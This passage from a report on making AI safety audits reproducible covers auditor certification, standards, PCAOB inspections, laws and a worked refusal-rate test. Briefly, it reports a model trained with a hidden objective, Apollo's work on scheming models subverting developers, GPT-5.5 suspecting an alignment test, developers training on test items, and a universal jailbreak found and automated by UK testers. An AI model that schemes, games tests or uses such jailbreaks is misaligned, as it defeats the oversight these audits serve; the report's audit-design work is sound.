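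An exam like this can show that someone knows the main ideas, and everyone who takes it is marked the same way. But in 100 seconds per question, a candidate cannot design a test, interview an evasive manager or decide whether a set of logs is good enough. ISACA relied on other qualifications to cover some of these skills. When it introduced the certificate in 2025, candidates had to hold a recognised credential in auditing or accounting, so an experienced machine learning researcher without one could not get the certificate. ISACA has since updated the entry requirements.

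Miller, who spoke at the accountants' panel, sees more value in certificates. In her view, certification as an auditor under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, shows clients that she can plan an evaluation, knows which controls to test and understands conflicts of interest. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed was more doubtful: "Some [certifications] just look nice", while others imply real ability, and it is hard to tell which are which. The UK government had the same difficulty in 2025, when it found that none of the existing certificates came from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service.

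Groves and colleagues also warn that experienced people may not bother with a certificate, because their clients already trust them. If only newcomers took the exam, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. The interviewees did not agree on who should award certificates, and many thought their own organisation was best placed to do it.

A practical exam would be more useful for repeatability. Examiners could give candidates the same file of evidence, ask each for a finding and the reason for it, and publish how often qualified candidates agreed. Employers would then learn something about how consistent the profession is, as well as how able an applicant is.

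### Software in place of staff

If there are too few auditors, software might do some of their work. According to Chambers, leading internal audit teams already use it to test transactions, pick samples, look for anomalies and summarise findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends automating audit procedures where feasible, partly because a program can apply the same method in every audit.

The saving depends on how much checking the software needs. Suppose the software did half the work on the thousand deployed systems, and staff spent a fifth of the time saved on checking its output. The number of staff would fall from 250 to 150. The saving would probably be smaller for frontier assessments, because more of the work is inventing tests and weighing ambiguous evidence.

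In the government institutes' joint tests, AI graders were more reliable on narrow questions than on overall verdicts. This suggests using software to find every log entry in which a monitor was switched off, and having a person decide whether the gaps matter. However, an assessor who used a developer's model to search that developer's logs would be relying on the company under examination.

The internal auditors in Chambers's survey named professional scepticism as the human skill that technology was least able to replace. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but someone still has to take responsibility for an audit. A lead auditor who cannot follow what the software did is in much the same position as one who puts their name to a subcontractor's work.

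### Why scarcity makes audits harder to repeat

When only a few people know how to do a job, they have little reason to write the method down. Their colleagues already know which prompts make a model perform better, and there is always another assessment to start. If one of them leaves for a developer, the assessor may be unable to repeat its own test, and the developer gains someone who knows how the test works.

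Training can also make assessors less alike. The UK government found that assurance providers mostly train AI auditors in-house, because relevant courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Each firm therefore teaches its own habits. Two auditors at the same firm may agree because the same person taught them, while an auditor from another firm may reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. A shared skills framework could reduce these differences between firms if it covers how auditors should make judgements as well as which subjects they should know.

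The shortage also limits who can check an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an oversight body could test an audit's quality by having a separate auditor repeat it with equivalent access. The second auditor needs the same rare skills, must have no disqualifying tie to the developer, and should not have helped with the first audit. The few people who qualify may be former colleagues of the first team, or may expect that team to review their own work next year.

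Qualified people also have to be available. If there are only 30 and existing assessments occupy all of them, a second team can start only when another developer's assessment is postponed. Repeating one assessment in five would take six more full-time staff, and someone would have to pay them to repeat assessments that had already produced a result.

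## Standards, accreditation and inspection of auditors

Repeating a whole audit is expensive, so other industries do it sparingly. They mostly try to make auditors interchangeable by giving them common standards, checking their competence and inspecting a sample of their work. A hospital can then rely on a blood test without knowing much about the laboratory that ran it. Some of these standards and checks exist for AI, but more of them cover how companies are managed than how models behave.

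### From standard to certificate

The most developed example starts with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit it against the standard, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. In Britain, the accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

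| Who or what is checked | Against which standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body, such as BSI |
| The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1, for management system audits in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, for AI | An accreditation body, such as UKAS |

ISO/IEC (2025) issued the first edition of 42006, the AI-specific standard for auditors, in July 2025. It has sections on conflicts of interest, technical competence, outside experts and surveillance after certification. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* adds that the standard details the expertise each role in an audit requires. One annex covers how to calculate an audit's length, and another provides a certificate template. Both could make audits more alike. A firm that spends two days at a company will probably find less than one that spends ten, and certificates are easier to compare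 if they share a layout.

UKAS piloted the arrangement, and by September 2025 it was conducting "witnessed assessments", in which an accreditation body watches auditors at work, in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies were close to finishing the process, and 12 more were going through it. BSI was the first to gain accreditation. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March, and LRQA has announced its own. UKAS has since ended the pilot and now handles applications routinely. PECB (2026) reports that it gained UKAS accreditation in August to certify individual AI auditors.

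Accreditation gives some assurance that auditors are competent and follow common rules, but it doesn't measure how often two auditors would reach the same verdict on the same company.

### What a certificate shows about a model

According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, ISO/IEC 42001 covers areas such as leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. A certificate therefore shows that an auditor found that a company's management of its AI met the standard, but not that any particular model is safe.

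Suppose one developer wants its chatbot to refuse 80 per cent of dangerous requests, and another wants 99 per cent. Both test their chatbots every month, investigate any shortfall and report it to senior managers. Both could earn a certificate, because the standard governs how a company sets and pursues its objectives and doesn't prescribe a refusal rate. The auditor might look at the monthly results to check that the company acts on them, but would not normally rerun the tests.

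A certificate also has a stated scope. If it covers only a company's customer service tools, it provides no evidence of how the company trains new models.

A working management system can help someone who wants to test a model, because the company should be able to produce records of which version it released, who approved it and which tests it ran. Without those records, a second team would struggle to repeat the tests.

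### Comparing laboratories

Testing laboratories face a more direct check, called proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same sample, such as water containing a small amount of lead, to many laboratories. Each measures it in its usual way and reports the result. The organiser then calculates a score for each laboratory:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the exercise

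The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation reflects how much scatter is acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores 3 or above, or −3 or below, has to find out what went wrong. Accreditation bodies generally expect laboratories to take part in a suitable scheme where one exists.

In an AI version of a proficiency test, ten teams could each measure how often the same saved version of a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. If the assigned value were 83 per cent and the standard deviation 2 points, a team that reported 79 per cent would score −2 and just pass. One that reported 75 per cent would score −4 and would need to find the cause before testing models for clients.

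In a proficiency test, the organiser can add a known amount of lead to water and check each laboratory's measurement against it. A chatbot's refusal rate has no such known value, so the organiser would have to compare each team's result with the teams' average, which cannot reveal an error they share. The organiser could instead plant a flaw in a model and see which teams find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which did not, had less access than the others, so the exercise tested access as well as skill.

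Singapore and South Korea's comparison of data leaks came closer to ordinary proficiency testing, but it had only two participants and no assigned value, so it could not show which institute's result was right when they differed. Both this comparison and Anthropic's exercise were research projects, not regular schemes in which an auditor could lose its accreditation for a poor result.

ISO/IEC 42006 has no section on such comparisons, although certification bodies could make their own by having several auditors judge the same company records.

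### Two options that Britain postponed

Besides certifying individuals, the UK government considered two ways to raise the quality of assurance firms. One was process certification, a quality mark for a particular method, such as a firm's way of auditing for bias. The other was accreditation of the firms themselves. In 2025 the government decided that the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from either.

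Process certification is the option most relevant to repeatability, since customers would know that two firms with the same certification used the same method. Because it is based on international standards, it could also help British firms sell abroad. The government's doubts came partly from experience in cybersecurity, where companies can have products certified under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. In a 2021 survey, respondents reported that approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms had opted out because of the cost. Cost might also lead small assurance firms to opt out of process certification.

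A delay of that length would be a serious problem for tests of frontier models. If METR had applied for a certificate when it introduced its new tasks in January 2026, Claude Mythos 5 could have become too capable for those tasks to measure before the certificate was issued. Certification would also make it harder for a firm to improve a method, because the certificate would apply to the version that was assessed.

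Accreditation was difficult because assurance firms offer such varied services that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them, and because there were few standards to base it on. The government thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible route in the near term. UKAS has since opened this route for ISO/IEC 42001, but this route doesn't cover firms that test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

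### Inspecting financial auditors

Standards and accreditation mostly check auditors before they do the work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit regulator that Congress set up after the Enron scandal, also reviews completed financial audits. Each year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

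Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and a few at random. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits where the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

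| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The years are inspection years, and the 2025 results came out in August 2026. For the 2025 results, inspectors looked at 64 audits at each of the four largest firms, 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton. Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that the findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm, although the Center is an industry body and has a reason to play them down.

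Even so, the results in the table are a warning for AI auditing. Financial auditors have detailed rules, professional exams and decades of practice, yet in 2023 inspectors found that about a quarter of the audits they examined at the four largest firms lacked enough evidence. Without inspections, readers of those audits would have had little way of knowing this. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) puts the rate across all inspected firms at 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024.

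The recent improvement may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that a fall as large as the one from 20 to 8 per cent would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. Something must have changed, but it could have been the auditors or the inspectors. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog post suggests that firms may have persuaded the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. The evidence for this is indirect. The board dated all four large firms' reports on the same day in 2025, but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. It also did not publish a study explaining the improvement, though it had published one the year before. The post describes its explanation as speculative,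 because the law keeps the process confidential.

Some evidence also suggests that low rates are possible without any interference. The four firms' combined rate was 12 per cent in 2020, and Deloitte's was 4 per cent. But the rates alone cannot settle the dispute. If the PCAOB had a second group of inspectors review some of the same audits, it could at least estimate how much the result depends on the inspectors.

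The board is also under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The board's 2026 budget is still substantial at $362.1 million, subject to the SEC's approval (PCAOB, 2025). However, that is about 9 per cent less than the year before, and the board has cut about 5 per cent of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant.

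*PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June that the PCAOB's new chair intended to revamp its inspection programme. That month the board also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved amendments to the quality control standard on November 2, and *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) gives December 15 as the date the standard takes effect.

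### An inspector for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit that sets standards for auditors, inspects their work, and can fine them or revoke their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards to give them legal weight, but the body could write and revise them as quickly as a private organisation can.

The proposal appeared in January 2026, before the latest dispute over the PCAOB, but it addresses some of the same problems. To make the body harder for one government to control, several governments could appoint and remove its board members, and its funding would come from varied sources. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. These arrangements might have protected the PCAOB from a change of administration, but they would be harder to set up, since several governments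 would have to agree and some of them are competing to lead in AI.

In the meantime, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent watchdogs. The watchdogs would report at least quarterly on the number and quality of audits, including how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They could start without a new law, but they could not force auditors or developers to hand over files.

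### What the law requires

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to have independent outside evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks. Exceptions include cases where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or where the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators can weaken the commitment.

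The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the harmonised standards were late. These European standards turn the law's general requirements into technical ones, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, companies and auditors have to interpret the requirements themselves.

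In the United States, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but neither it nor New York's law requires an audit. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains any departures and assesses the company's internal controls. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

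The audits may be hard to compare because, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out, they will check each company against its own framework. A developer with modest promises could pass easily while a more ambitious one failed. New York City's bias audits avoid this problem by using one formula for every employer. The act also directs auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but those are still developing for frontier AI safety.

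A second auditor might also have trouble checking the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that another auditor be able to reproduce the key steps, given the unredacted report and the same access. Illinois developers must keep the unredacted report, but the copy they publish and send to the state can be redacted. No state body has an explicit right to see the full version, according to DLA Piper (2026).

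The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a similar annual audit nationwide. It would also have the government license "independent verification organisations" to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These organisations would judge both whether a developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. The bill was still before House committees at the last update in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

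In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive outlined his own proposals for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing the development of frontier AI

The second and third would turn some of the voluntary arrangements of 2026 into legal duties, so a developer could no longer end an evaluator's access at will. For now they are only an outline, written by the head of a company that the law would cover. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Congress to become more open to regulation when Democrats take control of both houses in January, but says the White House may still resist.

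### Is it too early for standards?

Some of the methods now in use are poor, and a standard could make them compulsory. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Even a good test can become less reliable once companies have to pass it, because they may train their models to do well on the test without making them safer (Goodhart's law). Standards bodies also often take years to revise a standard, while a model's abilities can change within months, so auditors could end up checking requirements that no longer have much to do with the risk.

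*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges these dangers and recommends "durable goals but evolving practices". For example, a standard might require auditors to determine the limits of a model's capabilities in a dangerous field without specifying which test to use. The PCAOB's general standard takes roughly this approach. It sets out what auditors must achieve and gives broader guidance on how to achieve it.

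The FRONTIER Act would similarly require an organisation applying for a licence to submit its methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The government would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute".

This answers the objection about frozen methods but makes audits somewhat less repeatable. The bill's goal is for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two licensed organisations could both follow their approved plans, yet use different tests, value the benefits differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that if standards are too flexible, developers may shop around for a lenient auditor.

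The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulation, finds that the proposals cover the overriding of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments. A law can set a goal before these are in place, but without them it cannot ensure that two auditors would agree on whether a company has met that goal.

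The objection is much stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, which go out of date quickly, than for rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and report layout, which change slowly. Much of ISO/IEC 42006 consists of such rules, as does AEF-1, the evaluators' own checklist. Auditors could adopt them now with little risk of locking in a bad test. A legislature would be unwise to name a particular test of dangerous abilities, but a standard could require auditors to run the old and new versions of a test on the same model before dropping the old one, as OpenAI did when it replaced its biology tests.

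## A reproducible assurance process, step by step

An assessment is reproducible only if a second team can follow it from the company's first claim to the day the conclusion expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* outlines a standard workflow of scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, monitoring and reporting. The ten steps below follow a similar order, with separate steps for the claim, the registered plan and the second team's work because two teams can easily diverge at those points without noticing.

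| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Record | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The developer's safety argument | A sentence that a test could prove wrong | The claim and its assumptions | Insiders write it; outsiders challenge it |
| 2. Identify the system | Model, safeguards, settings | A saved version | Version number, instructions, filters, tools, temperature | Insiders supply it; outsiders check that customers get the same one |
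| 3. Fix the criteria | The claim; the cost of a wrong verdict | Sample size; a verdict for every possible result | Decision rule; grading guide with borderline cases | Outsiders, after hearing from insiders |
| 4. Register the plan | Results of steps 1 to 3 | A dated plan that nobody can quietly alter | The plan; every later change and the reason for it | Outsiders; a separate body holds the copy |
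| 5. Agree access | The plan | Accounts, documents, computing budget | Every request, grant and refusal | Both |
| 6. Run the tests | The plan, the system, test items | Graded answers | Every input, output, error and grade | Insiders first |
| 7. Analyse | Graded answers | An estimate with a margin of error | Calculations; excluded runs | The team that ran the test |
| 8. Redo a sample | The same procedure and access; fresh items | A second result | Both results; differences in method | Outsiders with no part in the first run |
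| 9. Report | Both results | A full report and a public summary | The company's objections; redactions | Outsiders write; insiders correct facts |
| 10. Set the expiry | The conclusion and its assumptions | An end date and a list of triggers | A log of changes to the system | Outsiders set it; insiders report changes |

### Starting from claims or from standards

In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators also start with the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. The principles cover only the risk that a scheming model escapes its developer's control, and Apollo describes them as a minimal starting point.

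According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer should be able to make four claims with confidence: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it in internal use, and the company would detect reasoning about subversion. Apollo is investigating the corresponding questions at OpenAI.

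*Frontier AI Auditing* has auditors verify claims too, but they also judge the company against regulations, its own policies and industry best practice. The audits have a wider scope, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The two approaches differ most when a company has made no claim about a danger. An evaluator who only checks the company's claims could miss the danger. Apollo partly avoids this by writing the list of necessary claims itself. An auditor who works from standards would notice the gap if a standard covered it, but *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that no accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough yet. For now, assessors could start from the company's claims and publish a list of those they expected but did not find.

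Some claims are also much harder to support than others. No sample of runs can prove that a model never attempted subversion, though a single attempt would disprove it. If reviewers read 2,995 randomly chosen runs and found no attempt, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 contained one. A million runs could still include nearly a thousand with an attempt.

### The claim and the system

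Suppose a developer wants to tell customers that its chatbot refuses more than 99 per cent of requests for software that steals passwords.

The first step is to claim no more than the test supports. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes two questions for any safety evaluation: what did it measure, and which claims does that support? Batalis gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in a laboratory protocol, which is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses blunt requests may comply with disguised ones.

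OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends stating whether a test is meant to measure a capability, check a safeguard or compare systems. If a developer claims that its safeguards can withstand experts, the testers should use the strongest credible attack within a set budget. The developer in the example makes a much narrower claim, which covers only single, undisguised requests in English for working code.

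Refusal must also be the right response to every request in the class. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that some risky requests are well meant, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The developer therefore excludes questions from people who want to protect their own passwords.

A percentage has to be calculated over a defined set of requests, and nobody has a list of every possible request for password-stealing software. The developer can instead write a recipe for generating requests. It might list 20 kinds of target, ten purposes and three lengths, and the developer would ask writers to pick a combination at random and write a request to fit it. The claim then applies to the requests this recipe would produce. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the key assumptions behind their evaluations. One assumption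 here is that the recipe's requests resemble those of real customers, which the developer could check against a sample of its logs.

The developer then saves the exact version of the chatbot, including its hidden instructions, filters and temperature setting. An external auditor compares the saved version with the developer's release records.

### The decision rule

If the chatbot's true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be:

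chance of no failures = 0.99ⁿ

If a chatbot's failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures is just above 5 per cent in 298 trials and just below it in 299. No failures in 299 trials therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time, but a pass does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true.

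The teams also need to agree on what they will conclude from any other result.

| Failures in 299 trials | Verdict | Chance of this result if the true rate is exactly 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claim supported | 5.0% |
| 1 to 6 | Neither supported nor refuted | 91.8% |
| 7 or more | Claim refuted | 3.2% |

It takes at least seven failures to refute the claim because a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would fail six or more times in about 8 per cent of tests, too often to rule out chance.

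Even a good chatbot will often fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the claimed limit, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. A larger test can allow some failures and still support the claim, such as one failure in 473 trials or four in 913. The same chatbot would pass the 913-trial test about half the time. A developer should choose the number of trials before testing, based on a realistic guess at the true failure rate.

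The grading guide needs to cover partial answers, which count as failures in this example. If a grader overlooked one failure in five, the test would need 373 trials without a recorded failure, instead of 299, to support the same claim. The 299 answers are few enough for two people to read them all separately and a third to settle any disagreements.

### Registering the plan

Pre-registering a test means filing the plan before anyone sees the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this for audits because it stops people from choosing the question or the pass mark to suit the data. According to *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, pre-registration also makes evaluators take the early planning stages seriously and shows whether the analysis led them to revise their goals.

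The plan in the example contains the claim, the recipe, the saved version, the grading guide and the table of verdicts. It also covers how to handle routine problems, such as server errors. If one team counts errors as refusals and another repeats the request, they could report different failure rates for the same chatbot.

When a plan is too sensitive to publish, a team can instead publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan's text. Changing even one word would change the hash, so a regulator who later receives the plan can confirm that it is the original.

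Auditors can pre-register their tests and still follow up surprises if they log each change and report unplanned tests separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope when they discover something important. If a tester notices that the chatbot seems more willing to help people who say they are teachers, the tester can send 50 more such requests, but should not add them to the 299.

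### Agreeing access

The outside team needs little access to send 299 requests, but it needs the company's promise not to block its account for sending them. It also needs release records to confirm the version. Other tests require more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said reproducing a test may require a model's weights. The agreement should promise the second team everything the first team gets.

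If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, rather than assume the missing evidence is favourable. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering result. A second team needs these protections at least as much as the first, because the company may see a team that overturns a good result as a troublemaker.

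### The first run

The in-house team writes 299 requests from the recipe, sends each one in a new conversation, and finds no failures. It keeps every request and answer, the time, the version and both readers' grades.

The result supports the claim only if the trials are independent. Suppose the team had written five versions of each of 60 requests, for 300 in total. In the worst case, the chatbot would treat all five versions alike, and the test would amount to 60 trials. No failures in 60 trials shows only that the failure rate is probably below 4.9 per cent.

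The team should also look for signs that the chatbot recognised the test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose in one experiment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was in an alignment test. A chatbot that suspects a test might refuse more often than usual, so someone should read a sample of its reasoning.

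Insiders are the natural choice for the first run because they can fix a broken test quickly and easily repeat the run whenever the model changes. But they have an interest in the result, and their requests may resemble ones the company used in training. In this example, the in-house result is therefore used only to decide whether the claim is worth sending to an outside team, and the verdict is based on the outside team's result.

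### The second team finds four failures

The outside team writes 299 new requests from the same recipe and finds four failures, or 1.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.4 per cent, so the true rate could easily be above or below the limit. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, four or more failures would occur 35 per cent of the time and four or fewer 82 per cent of the time, so the result neither supports nor refutes the claim.

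Without a written rule, both sides could claim to have won. A critic could say that 1.3 per cent is above the limit. The developer could combine the two samples and say that four failures in 598 trials is 0.7 per cent, which is below it. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows whether the true rate is below the limit. Even in the combined sample, a chatbot with a true rate of 1 per cent would produce four or fewer failures 29 per cent of the time. The developer might also re-examine the four failures and decide that some of those requests fell outside the class. Under the registered rule, the test did not establish the claim.

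The developer will probably want another try. If it gets one under the same rule, a chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent has about a 9.7 per cent chance of passing at least once, nearly double the intended risk. A plan that allows two attempts should therefore require no failures in 368 trials at each attempt, instead of 299.

The evidence that the in-house team did something wrong is weak. If the two samples were equally difficult and the teams equally strict, all four failures would appear in the same team's sample about 12 per cent of the time. The outside team would have needed to find at least six failures, and the in-house team none, for that probability to fall below 5 per cent.

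The teams can learn more by trying each other's requests and grading each other's responses. If the outside team sends the in-house requests and also finds no failures, the difference probably comes from the requests or from chance. If the in-house readers grade the outside team's four failures as refusals, the grading guide needs work. Each team should grade without seeing the other's grades.

For an audit of a whole company, the second team can redo a random sample of the work. If the first team judged 200 controls and got 20 wrong, a second team that rechecked 20 at random would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one mistake, though it would still have to recognise it. Someone outside the first team should choose the sample, and only after that team has finished, so that the team cannot take extra care over those controls.

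### Reporting the result

The public summary could report that an outside team found four failures in 299 trials, that the true rate is probably between 0.4 and 3.4 per cent, and that the test did not establish the claimed limit of 1 per cent. It should name the version and the class of requests, and include the in-house result, since leaving that out would hide half the evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a standard report that states the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, and the record includes its objections and the auditor's replies. If the company publishes its own summary, the auditor attests that it is fair. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy, and would set a time limit on the redaction process. It also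 wants evaluators to be able to speak to the company's board without going through management.

In-house teams should use the same template as external auditors, so that a reader can compare the two teams' reports line by line. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets out reporting principles meant to apply to developers, government agencies and outside evaluators.

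### When the conclusion expires

A conclusion about a saved version of a model remains true of that version, but customers may soon be using another. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lose its status when any of them changes materially. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends repeating safeguard tests when the model is trained further, given a new tool, or integrated into a larger system, or when its safeguards change.

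Changes outside the company can also make retesting necessary. The UK's AISI includes new ways of getting round safeguards among the events that call for fresh testing. A newly published jailbreak could make a chatbot more dangerous even if the company hasn't changed it.

For the password example, a reasonable set of triggers would be:

- a new model version, or further training of the old one
- a change to the filters or hidden instructions
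- a new tool, such as the ability to run code
- a published jailbreak that works on the chatbot
- six months since the test, even if nothing else has happened

Some of these need a full retest and others only a quick check. For instance, a published jailbreak would not refute a claim about undisguised requests, but customers might wrongly assume the certificate covers it.

For an audit of a whole company, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of internal AI use and detailed reports at least every quarter.

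### Secret questions and gamed tests

A team that publishes its test items lets anyone repeat the test, but developers can then train on those items. If the team keeps them secret, outsiders cannot rerun the test or check whether the items were fair.

The best answer is to publish the recipe and let each team write new items from it, as the outside team did in the example. This is also a stronger check than rerunning the old items, because a model that has only learned the old items will do worse on new ones. The first team can give its items to a regulator for safekeeping and publish them once it has stopped using them. This will not work for every subject, because in biology, for example, the questions and answers may be dangerous to publish.

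*Frontier AI Auditing* exempts techniques unique to one auditor from reproducibility. This gives auditors a reason to invent better methods, but it means that only the inventor can repeat part of the audit. An oversight body could at least watch the inventor use the technique on a model with a known flaw.

To discourage training on the test, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test items without consent. Auditors can also add a "canary", a distinctive piece of text that should appear nowhere else. If a model can reproduce it, the test file has probably got into the training data. But a canary would not reveal that staff had studied the recipe and written thousands of similar training examples. Training on those examples might make the chatbot safer only on this class of request, and the ten steps would not detect this unless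 someone tested other classes too.

### Red-teaming

Free-form attacks are the hardest tests to repeat, because experts follow hunches and learn as they go. But these experts also find things that a fixed procedure misses. OpenAI reports that expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The testers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a program that applied the jailbreak automatically. A chatbot could pass the password test with no failures and still be vulnerable to such an attack.

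A second team can easily check a successful attack by trying the same jailbreak on the same version, but a failure to find one is much harder to reproduce, because other experts might have succeeded. Red teams should therefore record their hours, skills, tools and budget, and report a clean result as "no successful attack in 100 hours" instead of "secure". In another of the institute's tests, which measured hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

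Two red teams working separately can also roughly estimate how many jailbreaks they both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 jailbreaks, the other finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's jailbreaks, so it may have found about a third of all there are, which would put the total at about 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 would remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

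Each discovery can then become a new class of request with its own recipe and decision rule. Red-teaming finds weaknesses, and the standard procedure measures how often they cause failures. It remains unclear how to divide a limited budget between the two, or how much red-teaming is enough to justify a claim that no serious weaknesses remain.

### Models that change every week

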